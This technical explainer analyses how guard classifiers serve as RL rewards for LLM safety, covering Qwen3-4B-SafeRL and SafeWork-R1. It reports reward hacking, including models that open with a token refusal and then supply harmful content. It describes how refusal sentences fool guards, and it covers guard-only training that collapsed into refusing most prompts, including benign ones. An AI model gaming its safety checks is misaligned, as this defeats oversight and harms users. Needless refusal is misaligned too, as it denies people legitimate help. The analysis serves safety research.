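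The three labels can also serve as three reward levels. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) uses them to train an attacking model, which earns 0 when the target's response is safe, ½ when it is controversial and 1 when it is unsafe. Maximizing this score alone led to reward hacking, in which the attacker elicited harmful responses that had drifted from its assigned request.

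### Accuracy on traces and refusals

To test the classifier on reasoning traces, Qwen gave reasoning models prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and had people label what the models wrote. The 4-billion-parameter classifier scored 84.0 in strict mode, compared with 81.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best earlier guard. In loose mode it scored 80.2, slightly worse than PolyGuard, though Qwen says its classifier significantly outperforms all earlier guards on this test.

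If an F1 of 84.0 came from precision and recall of 84% each, the classifier would miss 16 of every 100 harmful outputs, and 16 of every 100 outputs it flagged would be harmless. Qwen doesn't report precision and recall separately for traces, so it isn't clear which kind of error is more common. When the classifier is used as a reward, false alarms make the model too cautious, and misses teach it that some harmful responses are acceptable.

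For refusals, Qwen reports both precision and recall. On WildGuardTest, a public set of labelled prompts and responses, the 4-billion-parameter model detects refusals with a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 83.3%. The high recall means that a penalty on refusals would be hard for a model in training to evade. But about one in six of the responses that the classifier labels as refusals are not refusals. If these tend to be partial answers with many warnings, which seems likely, the penalty would also fall on some of the safe completions that the developer wants to encourage.

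### What changes when a filter becomes a reward

A filter usually checks responses from a model that never trained against it, so if it misses 5% of the harmful ones today, it will probably miss about 5% next week. In reinforcement learning, the score changes how the model responds, so the miss rate may change too.

Suppose a model gives eight harmful responses to the same prompt, and the classifier wrongly labels one of them safe. With a reward of 1 for safe and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The mislabeled response gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes that response more likely, along with whatever set it apart from the others. If the mistake was random, this has little effect. But if the response had a feature that regularly leads to this mistake, later batches will contain more of that feature,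 and the classifier will miss more harmful responses. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work as a reward, because it doesn't distinguish scattered errors from errors with a common cause.

A model trained only for safety can also get a safe rating from the classifier by refusing. Penalizing refusals rightly removes this easy option, but it also means the model gains more from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

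The helpfulness part of the reward also affects safety. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts from a small Qwen chat model, filtered out unsafe ones with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and used a helpfulness reward model to choose the best of the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen response was safe. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the share of chosen responses judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The filter and the candidates were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which of the remaining responses each reward model preferred.

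Wachi and colleagues also show that, in principle, choosing from more samples can make this much worse. If 1% of responses are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the best of 100 samples is harmful about 63% of the time, and the best of 500 about 99%. They selected among finished responses without training a model, so their numbers don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. But training with rewards from both a guard and a helpfulness model also favours responses that satisfy both, including harmful ones that the guard misses.

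### The refusal-cue shortcut

At least one type of guard classifier error has a common cause. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful response can make a guard classify it as safe. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, Qwen's parent company.

They began with two public datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A classifier trained on such data can learn to label nearly all refusals correctly from an opening such as "I cannot fulfill your request", without using the text that follows.

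The researchers then took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest and inserted one of three refusal sentences at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. For comparison, they also tried three other sentences at the beginning, including "The capital of France is Paris." They counted a failure when a guard had correctly flagged the original and at least one of the three sentences changed its verdict. These are the results for sentences at the beginning:

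| Guard | Failures with refusal sentences | Failures with other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

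WildGuard and both versions of GuardReasoner, which were trained on the lopsided datasets, have three of the four highest failure rates. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with a wider range of safe responses, such as explanations and offers of other help, and refusal sentences affected them only slightly more than the control sentences did.

Qwen3Guard is affected, but much less than WildGuard. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference between refusals and controls is about six responses out of 282, which is weak evidence on its own. The effect is clearer in the smallest version, which fails on 16.67% of responses when the refusal comes at the end. Another sentence, "As a helpful and respectful assistant, I cannot help with this", was more effective than these three against the 8-billion-parameter version and made it fail 8.16% of the time.

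Feng and colleagues didn't test the 4-billion-parameter version that Qwen used for its reward. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family, so this version probably falls between the other two sizes. They tested Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Loose mode might be easier to fool, since a response's rating would only have to drop from unsafe to controversial to pass.

A penalty for refusing would also miss most of these responses, it seems, even though they combine a token refusal with harmful content. When a refusal sentence caused the 8-billion-parameter version to label a harmful response safe, it also switched the refusal label from "No" to "Yes" only 18.6% of the time.

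Feng and colleagues repaired each guard without retraining it, by finding the internal components that respond to the shortcut and switching them off. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, disabling 0.7% of the components cut failures at the beginning of a response from 6.03% to zero and barely changed ordinary accuracy. The smallest version improved almost as much but missed slightly more harmful responses overall than before. Nobody has reported using a repaired guard as a reward.

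### Guards as rewards in practice

Inserting sentences by hand shows that a weakness exists, but not that reinforcement learning will find it. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it can. They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps and set the reward on harmful prompts using the probability that WildGuard assigned to "harmful". Two other judges, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, monitored the responses without influencing the training.

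The share of responses that gpt-oss judged harmful but WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% early in training to 2.01% later. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, as we would expect from the shortcut. Qwen3Guard showed no such rise and labelled only 18 of 310 of these late responses unsafe. Lee and colleagues counted its "controversial" labels as safe, so strict mode might have caught more.

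This result comes from one training run, and a second run with a different random seed showed a smaller rise that could have been chance. No human checked the WildGuard responses, and gpt-oss may have flagged too many. People who audited runs that used Jev, a commercial judge, found harm in only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Still, the WildGuard runs had mixed results on the usual benchmarks. Attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in the other, but scores on StrongREJECT, a similar test, got worse in both.

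The form of the reward also mattered. When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard. When Lee and colleagues rounded that probability to 0 or 1, the amount rose in both runs, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. With rounding, every response got the same reward in 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups. In the main runs, which used probabilities, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. Qwen based its rewards on Qwen3Guard's labels, which discard the same information as rounding does. It could probably have used the probability of the word "Safe" instead, much as Lee and colleagues did with WildGuard's output. It is uncertain whether that would have helped, because Lee and colleagues tested rounding on one small chat model that writes no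 reasoning trace.

Qwen anticipated that a model might learn to exploit its classifier, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls "metric hack", so it measured the trained model's safety with two other judges. One was Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, which comes from the same family as the models that labelled Qwen3Guard's data. The other was WildGuard, which later turned out to be the guard that refusal sentences mislead most often. A model that had learned to refuse first and comply afterwards could have scored well with WildGuard too.

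## Combining safety, helpfulness and refusal in one reward: Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

Qwen used its guard classifier to train Qwen3-4B, an existing 4-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without writing a reasoning trace first. It tried two rewards. The first scored only safety, and the resulting model refused nearly everything in the test set. The second also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals, and by Qwen's measurements it made the model much safer without making it refuse more often. Qwen released the second model's weights on Hugging Face as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

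DeepSeek applied only one of its two scores to each prompt, so it never had to weigh them against each other. Because Qwen's second reward applies both to every response, Qwen had to set one penalty for a harmful answer and another for a refusal.

### The two formulas

Write $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for the reasoning trace and $y$ for the final answer. The guard-only reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is

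$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ "Safe"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A "controversial" label on either part earns 0, because this reward uses the guard's strict mode.

For the hybrid reward, Qwen added WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a reward model that rates how helpful the final answer is. With $W(x,y)$ for its score, the reward is

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, W(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, W(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ W(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

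Taking the minimum caps the reward at −10 for an unsafe response, however useful it would be, and at −5 for a refusal. A response whose WorldPM score is below its cap keeps that lower score. A safe answer that isn't a refusal gets its WorldPM score.

Like DeepSeek, Qwen gives the reasoning trace only to the safety scorer. A dangerous trace caps the reward for the whole response at −10, so a model that works out the doses in its trace and then refuses scores no better than one that gives them to the user.

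In Safe RLHF, the penalty for harm rises and falls during training to keep average harm under a limit. Qwen fixed its penalties in advance, which is simpler but makes the choice of values matter a great deal. Qwen doesn't explain why it chose 5 and 10, report trying other values, or give the usual range of WorldPM's scores. If safe answers nearly always score above −5, they score higher than refusals, and refusals score higher than unsafe answers. If WorldPM sometimes gives a clumsy safe answer −7, a polite refusal could score higher than that answer.

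### Two loose definitions

Qwen defines "is_safe" for the guard-only formula but never defines "is_unsafe", which the hybrid formula uses. If "is_unsafe" covers anything the guard doesn't label "Safe", controversial responses have their reward capped at −10. If it covers only responses labelled "Unsafe", controversial ones keep their full helpfulness score, and a reply that names two sedatives for the neighbour's dog could get the highest reward in its group. The first reading seems a little more likely, because Qwen writes just after the formula that the guard provides "is_safe". But anyone who wants to copy the method has to guess, and the two versions could produce quite different models.

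Qwen defines refusal broadly. It instructs the guard to count a response as a refusal if the assistant "refused to answer or did not comply" with the request. A safe completion that explains the danger of drugging the dog and suggests talking to the neighbour doesn't comply, so the guard might well classify it as a refusal, and the formula would then cap its reward at −5.

Qwen's model card for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL describes a "moderate penalty for unnecessary refusals", but the formula applies the penalty whether or not a refusal is necessary. For example, it penalizes the model for flatly refusing a request for a working bomb design.

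### Rewards within a group

Suppose the model writes four responses to one risky prompt: a good safe answer that WorldPM scores +3, a bland safe answer that it scores +1, a refusal, and an unsafe answer. Qwen doesn't give its formula for the advantages, so the figures here use DeepSeek's group-relative formula.

| Response | Hybrid reward | Hybrid advantage | Guard-only reward | Guard-only advantage |
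|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safe answer | +3 | +1.12 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Bland safe answer | +1 | +0.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Refusal | −5 | −0.44 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Unsafe answer | −10 | −1.42 | 0 | −1.73 |

The hybrid rewards have a mean of −2.75 and a standard deviation of about 5.12. Training makes the refusal and the unsafe answer less likely and both safe answers more likely, with a slightly larger increase for the good answer than for the bland one. The guard-only reward reinforces the refusal exactly as strongly as the good answer.

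If the model writes three refusals and one unsafe answer, the hybrid rewards are −5, −5, −5 and −10, with a mean of −6.25. Each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and the unsafe answer gets −1.73, the same as under the guard-only reward. The hybrid reward penalizes refusals but still reinforces them here because no response in the group scores higher.

If the fourth response is instead a bland safe answer worth +1, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. So the refusal penalty works only when the model sometimes produces something other than a refusal.

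Qwen3-4B was a good candidate in this respect. Before the safety training, WildGuard judged 59.0% of its thinking-mode responses safe and 6.5% refusals. If all the refusals were safe, a little over half of its responses were safe without being refusals. A model that initially refused 95% of the time would be much harder to change. If each response had the same independent chance of being a refusal, all the responses in a group of eight would be refusals about 66% of the time. If they all scored −5, the model would learn nothing from that group.

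Unsafe responses also shrink the difference in advantage between more and less helpful answers. In the four-way example, the good answer's advantage is only 0.39 higher than the bland one's, because the unsafe response's −10 inflates the standard deviation. In a group of two good answers and two bland ones, the advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. Early in training, then, the hybrid reward should mostly teach the model to avoid harm. Once harmful responses and refusals become rare, the model increases its reward mainly by raising its WorldPM score, so any quirks in WorldPM's scoring have more influence on training.

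### How much risk the model should take

The two ceilings also determine when it pays to attempt an answer. Suppose a careful answer earns +1 if the guard passes it and −10 if the guard flags it, which happens with probability $p$. Its average reward is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-10) = 1 - 11p$$

A refusal earns −5, so answering has the higher average reward when $p$ is below 6/11, or about 55%. Under the guard-only reward, any risk makes refusing better.

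Scaling the rewards within each group complicates this calculation, but the hybrid reward clearly favors answering even when the risk of being flagged is high. With a refusal ceiling of −1 instead of −5, the break-even point would fall from 55% to 18%. Qwen's choice of −5 makes sense if the guard often flags careful answers by mistake, but if the flags are mostly right, that choice encourages the model to risk answering harmful requests it could have declined.

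### Training on harmful prompts

Qwen took its training prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and used only the harmful ones, so neither reward scored the model's responses to harmless requests. Some of the prompts were plain requests, and others were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get around a model's safety training.

Qwen3-4B generated eight responses to each prompt. To get a meaningful signal from every prompt, the Qwen team discarded those for which all eight responses were safe or all eight were unsafe. It did this for each mode, keeping 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. If both modes started with the same prompts, Qwen3-4B was about twice as likely to give a mixture of safe and unsafe responses when it reasoned first.

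This filter suits the guard-only reward, which produces no learning when every response gets the same score, but it suits the hybrid reward less well. If Qwen3-4B answered a prompt with four refusals and four careful safe completions, the filter would discard the prompt as uniformly safe, even though it would be ideal for training the model not to refuse. The filter also discards the prompts on which the original model failed every time. These are presumably some of the hardest, and a partly trained model might have begun to answer them safely.

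Qwen trained the model with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which it describes as stable and efficient. Qwen doesn't say how many responses the model generated for each prompt during the training itself, or how many steps the training ran.

### The results

Qwen tested all three versions of the model on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 and WildGuard each judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The last four columns below give scores on tests of general ability: Arena-Hard-v2 for open-ended requests, AIME25 for competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming and GPQA for difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

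| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, original model | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Non-thinking, original model | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
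| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |

The guard-only model is nearly perfectly safe on this test set but also nearly useless, apparently because it learned to refuse anything that looks like a WildJailbreak prompt. It can still answer other questions. It solves slightly more of the AIME25 problems than the original model, and its win rate on Arena-Hard-v2 falls by only two points in thinking mode.

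With the hybrid reward, the model's safety rate in thinking mode, as measured by WildGuard, rises from 59.0% to 97.4%, while its refusal rate barely changes. The model must have learned to respond to many harmful prompts without refusing, in ways that WildGuard classifies as safe. This is the best evidence in Qwen's report that a model can learn safe completions from a reward. In non-thinking mode, the refusal rate falls from 12.9% to 5.3%.

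It is harder to tell which part of the reward caused the improvement, because the hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty at the same time and Qwen doesn't test either one alone. WorldPM probably gives most refusals a low score anyway, so the −5 ceiling on refusals might add very little, but it could also account for most of the effect. One more training run, with the helpfulness score and the unsafe ceiling but no refusal ceiling, would have done much to settle this.

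### The second judge

Qwen's summary of the hybrid results uses WildGuard's figures, which show safety rising "from approximately 60 to over 97". With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the same model scores 83.4% in thinking mode. That is still almost double the original 43.8%, but it leaves 16.6% of responses unsafe, compared with 2.6% according to WildGuard.

Part of the disagreement existed before training, when Qwen3-235B was already stricter by 15.2 percentage points on the original model and 14.0 on the hybrid one. But WildGuard misses most of the failures that remain after training. If we assume that Qwen3-235B flags everything WildGuard flags, WildGuard missed 27% of the responses that Qwen3-235B flagged before training and 84% of those it flagged afterwards.

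The model may have learned to fool guard classifiers, but there is a simpler explanation. Qwen trained it against a guard, which would naturally remove the kinds of harm that guards recognize and leave mostly harm that they miss, even if the model never learned to fool them. Either way, the hybrid model looks safer by a guard classifier's rate than by the other judge's.

It is also possible that Qwen3-235B is too strict. Qwen didn't have people label any of these responses, and it doesn't say whether the judges read the reasoning traces or only the answers.

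Qwen gives one example of how blurry the line between harmful and harmless answers can be. The user asks how someone might arrange a grandmother's fatal fall down the stairs and make it look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invents an architect who rigs a step with a hidden mechanism, plants clues and manipulates the investigation. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL instead advises the user on writing the scene, suggesting that they give the character a believable motive, leave the cause of the accident ambiguous, show the guilt that follows and avoid explicit instructions.

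The second answer is clearly better, and a novelist could use it. A strict judge might still object, since it helps with a story about disguising a murder. Qwen doesn't say how typical the example is, and it omits the reasoning traces from both responses.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Qwen presents the low refusal rate as evidence that the hybrid reward avoids over-refusal. But it gives a single rate for a test set in which more than 90% of the prompts are harmful, and doesn't say how many of the refusals were to benign prompts.

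If the guard-only model's 95.2% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,104 of them. Only 2,000 are harmful, so it must have refused at least 104 of the 210 benign ones, or about half. In non-thinking mode, the same calculation gives at least 135 benign prompts refused.

We can infer almost nothing about over-refusal from the hybrid model's refusal rate of 6.2%, or about 137 refusals. If all of those were on harmful prompts, the model refused none of the harmless requests in the set, and if all were on benign prompts, it refused 65% of them. The true share is probably much closer to zero, because the training discouraged refusing in general. But the model learned this entirely from harmful prompts, and Qwen doesn't show that it also made the model less likely to refuse benign ones.

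Separate rates would have been easy to report. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) tests safety on the same 2,000 harmful prompts and over-refusal on the same 210 benign prompts. Its other over-refusal tests include 250 prompts from XSTest and 1,319 from OR-Bench-Hard. A separate over-refusal rate would still be based on a small sample. If a model refused 10% of the 210 benign prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about four percentage points.

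### How far the safety gain extends

The training and test prompts both come from WildJailbreak, so the test measures how well the model handles new prompts of the kind it was trained on. Qwen reports no other safety benchmark for the hybrid model.

Tests with fixed prompts can also overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, uses both direct jailbreaks and an adaptive attack called PAIR. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 99.10 out of 100 on the direct jailbreaks but 38.00 on PAIR, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.13 and 11.11. The hybrid model could have a similar weakness despite scoring 97.4% on WildJailbreak, and nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of it.

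### The cost in capability

Qwen concludes that the hybrid model "retains high general capability". That is broadly fair, but in thinking mode its scores fell on all three tests with objectively correct answers: from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, from 65.6 to 63.5 on AIME25 and from 48.4 to 47.5 on LiveCodeBench.

The last two drops are small enough to be noise. AIME25 has 30 problems, so a drop of 2.1 points is less than one problem. The GPQA drop is harder to attribute to noise. If Qwen used GPQA Diamond, the common 198-question version, the model answered about nine fewer questions correctly. Qwen gives no margins of error, but the guard-only model also lost 2.8 points on GPQA in thinking mode, which makes chance a slightly less convincing explanation. In non-thinking mode, GPQA scores hardly changed under either reward.

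This pattern suggests that the training somewhat damaged the model's long reasoning. The training mix had no science or mathematics to maintain those skills, which may be enough to explain the damage. The guard's judgments of the trace could also have changed how the model reasons. Qwen didn't run the same training with a reward for the answer alone, which would separate these explanations.

The Arena-Hard-v2 score, a win rate in comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, instead rose from 13.7 to 16.6. (The model card calls it a win rate against GPT-4.1, while the technical report lists GPT-4.1 without specifying its role.) Qwen attributes the gain to WorldPM. It is a little surprising that scoring helpfulness on harmful prompts alone would improve answers to ordinary ones. The model may have become more helpful in general, or it may have picked up a style that both WorldPM and the benchmark's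 judge score highly. Answer lengths would be the first thing to check, but Qwen doesn't report them.

### The same model with a live filter

Qwen also tried leaving the weights of Qwen3-4B unchanged and monitoring its output with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of the guard that checks text as the model writes it. Qwen did this with a framework called CARE, which holds back a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard detects something unsafe, CARE deletes the recent text, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times.

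In non-thinking mode, the filter worked about as well as retraining. Qwen3-235B judged 85.7% of the filtered responses safe, compared with 86.5% of the hybrid model's. In thinking mode, it judged 72.0% of the filtered responses safe, compared with 83.4% of the hybrid model's. The filter delayed responses by an average of 70 tokens in non-thinking mode and 101 in thinking mode. Qwen doesn't report refusal rates or mathematics scores for the filtered model.

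The filter looks like a reasonable alternative for a company that hosts the model, at least when the model answers without a reasoning trace. But like DeepSeek's risk control system, it doesn't protect people who download the weights and run them without it.

### Whether Qwen used this for its main models

The experiment covers one small model, and the results might not hold for larger ones. If larger models are less prone to collapse into refusing, as the results in *Don't Walk the Line* suggest, a flagship model might need the refusal penalty less than Qwen3-4B did.

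Qwen doesn't seem to have said publicly that it trained any flagship with the hybrid reward, but its later models resist jailbreaks well. In *aiXamine*, the four Qwen3.5 models tested scored between 98.57 and 99.24 overall on jailbreak robustness, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Even the 4-billion-parameter version scored 97.00 on the adaptive PAIR attack. Guard-based rewards could explain these scores, but so could many other kinds of safety training. In its model card for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen highlights reinforcement learning in large numbers of agent environments, where a model practises multi-step tasks.

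Less information is available about the largest models. Alibaba had published no technical report when it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training data and methods as undisclosed. Qwen did release the weights of the underlying model, its first open release in the Max class.

Alibaba said more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, the company filtered parts of the training data to remove offensive hacking skills, and added datasets and later-stage training to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The later-stage training might include a reward from a guard classifier, but Mint doesn't describe the method. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte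 to US rivals*, Alibaba kept the model's weights private and promised to release smaller versions.

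## How other Chinese developers reward safety

Shanghai AI Laboratory adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, and it trained its safety judge on labels that separate justified refusals from needless ones. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the method and the reasoning model of the same name, which the laboratory made by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text. Two other projects have published less about how they reward safety. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, has described how it trained its LongCat-Flash-Thinking model, and Huawei and Zhejiang University have released a modified DeepSeek-R1.

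### The judges behind SafeWork-R1

The laboratory trained three judges, which it calls verifiers, for safety, values and knowledge. To train the safety verifier, it had Google's Gemini 2.0 and the open model InternVL2.5-78B respond to risky prompts, many of them with pictures. Annotators then put each response into one of six classes:

- safe with refusal
- safe with warning
- safe without risk
- unsafe
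- unnecessary refusal
- illogical completion

For the question about quieting a neighbour's dog, a flat refusal would presumably be "safe with refusal", and a reply that explains the danger of sedatives and suggests talking to the neighbour would be "safe with warning". Qwen3Guard can mark the flat refusal as a refusal, but it cannot mark whether the refusal is justified.

The laboratory trained its safety verifier on 45,000 of these samples. To keep the verifier from approving every refusal, it added 20,000 harmless questions from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, with both compliant answers and refusals. It also used data from WildGuard, but generated and labelled new responses. That might make the verifier less prone to the refusal-cue shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in guards trained on the original labels, though the laboratory reports no test of this.

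The finished verifier has only 7 billion parameters but outperforms much larger general models on most of the laboratory's tests. Its F1 score on the laboratory's own test set is 79.2, compared with 69.3 for GPT-4.1, the next best model. It does worse on SIUO, a benchmark in which a harmless question and a harmless picture can together lead to an unsafe answer. Its accuracy on SIUO is 88.6%, compared with 98.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has no special training as a judge.

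The value verifier is much larger, at 72 billion parameters, and labels each response "good" or "bad". The laboratory trained it on 80,000 samples covering more than 70 kinds of situation in which values conflict. For a malicious prompt, annotators could label a response "good" only if it actively guided the conversation towards something constructive. A bare refusal doesn't do that, so this verifier should penalize it even when refusing is justified.

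The value verifier can also output the probability of the word "good" as a score. Given what Lee and colleagues found about rounding, this score is probably better than the verdict alone. The laboratory doesn't state which it used in training.

Reasoning before scoring made little difference to the value verifier, which averaged 88.1% with reasoning and 88.2% without. Reasoning seems to help a judge more in mathematics and science. Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that a judge comparing the model's answers with reference answers was right 98.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 94.0% when it didn't. A fixed set of rules was right 80.9% of the time. Checking whether two expressions are equal takes several steps, but a value judgment may depend more on what the judge has learned to consider acceptable.

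The knowledge verifier has less to do with harm. The laboratory trained it to prefer answers that are both correct and confident, so that the model wouldn't earn full reward for a lucky guess.

### Adding the scores together

The laboratory computes the total reward as a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{visual}} + w_2 R_{\text{helpful}} + w_3 R_{\text{format}} + w_4 R_{\text{task}}$$

The visual term rewards attention to the important parts of an image, and the format term checks that the model puts its reasoning between the right tags. The task term penalizes harmful output and rewards factual accuracy and good values, so it presumably uses the verifiers' scores. The helpful term rewards accurate answers to harmless prompts and "risk-aware responses" to dangerous ones.

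The laboratory says it set the weights to comparable scales so that no term would dominate, but it doesn't publish them or explain how it converts the six safety classes into a number. If "safe with refusal" and "safe with warning" earn the same score, any preference for the warning has to come from terms other than the safety verifier's.

To see how the sum works, suppose the weights are equal, the helpful and task scores run from 0 to 1, and the other two terms are the same for every response. Three replies to the dog question might then score as follows, if the helpful term measured only usefulness to the user:

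| Response | Helpful | Task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a sedative and a dose | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning with other suggestions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The warning scores well above the other two responses, but the dangerous answer ties with the refusal because its usefulness offsets its harm. If the helpful term instead rewards awareness of risk, as the laboratory describes, the dangerous answer should score low on both terms and rank below the refusal. The result therefore depends heavily on the helpful term, and the laboratory doesn't say which model or rule computes it. Qwen's hybrid reward depends less on the helpfulness scorer in this case, because it caps the reward for any response labelled unsafe at −10.

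The laboratory also gives a reason to doubt fixed weights. In a later stage of training, SafeWork-R1 learns to search the web and state how confident it is in its answers. The laboratory wants the model to be both accurate and reliable, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right, and says that adjusting the weights for these two goals by hand typically fails to keep training stable. So it uses a multiplier that changes during training, as Safe RLHF does:

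$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\big(\beta(\eta - U)\big)$$

Here $U$ is the current reliability, $\eta$ is the minimum the laboratory wants (0.9), and $\beta$ sets how quickly the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. If reliability is below 0.9, $\lambda$ grows and reliability counts for more in the next update. Safety and helpfulness seem to conflict in much the same way, but the laboratory doesn't explain why fixed weights are good enough for those two goals.

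One detail of the algorithm probably does help with safety. The laboratory defines a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference in scores has little effect. In the earlier example, where three refusals score 0.99 and a careful safe completion scores 0.97, DeepSeek's formula gives the refusals +0.58 and the completion −1.73, while the laboratory's gives +0.005 and −0.015. However, in its next stage the laboratory switched to "the standard GRPO algorithm" for safety and value prompts, which does divide by the standard deviation. The laboratory also says it used its own algorithm to stabilize that stage, but doesn't explain how it used both.

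### Training safety late

The laboratory first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's general abilities, then trained safety, values and general ability together. It chose this order because it had noticed that models tend to lose their safety training when they are later trained on complex tasks, and because it expected a more capable model to understand risky prompts better.

DeepSeek also left safety until late, using its harmlessness reward only in R1's last 400 steps, and Meituan trained for safety at the end, after merging three copies of its model. It had trained the copies separately on science and mathematics, programming, and tool use, because mixing these subjects had made training less effective. To merge them, it scaled their changes to similar sizes, dropped some that seemed redundant, and erased those that ran against the majority. This could easily damage behaviour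 that none of the copies had been trained on. Meituan then ran a final round of reinforcement learning on general prompts, partly to "prevent any regression of core competencies like safety after fusion".

For prompts without a checkable answer, Meituan used one reward model, trained on preferences that people and models had annotated together. Meituan doesn't mention a separate safety scorer in its description of the reward system. Safety could still affect the overall score, because annotators may prefer a careful answer to a dangerous one. But with a single score, the developer has little control over how much safety counts, and the annotators have a harder job, as Dai and colleagues found.

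The last stage of SafeWork-R1's training is the search stage, and its published objective contains terms for accuracy and reliability but none for harm. If complex tasks do erode a model's safety training, this stage could undo some of the earlier work. The laboratory doesn't compare the model's safety before and after the search stage.

### What the judges read

Meituan's reward model reads only the final answer, so a harmful reasoning trace can't lower the score.

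The laboratory is less clear about whether SafeWork-R1's safety verifier read the model's reasoning trace during reinforcement learning. It says the verifier can judge "with and without explicit reasoning traces" and scores "final outputs", but those traces could be either the model's or the verifier's own reasoning before it gives a verdict. The rest of the laboratory's description of the reward doesn't settle the question.

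It did consider harmful traces a problem. It observes that reasoning models often write sensitive material while thinking and then give a safe answer, and its remedy was to make the model think less. For each prompt, it sorted the responses by length and split them into a shorter half and a longer half. It then adjusted the advantages:

$$A' = A + \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha \cdot \text{mean reward of the longer half} & \text{for a shorter response} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha \cdot \text{the response's own reward} & \text{for a longer response} \end{cases}$$

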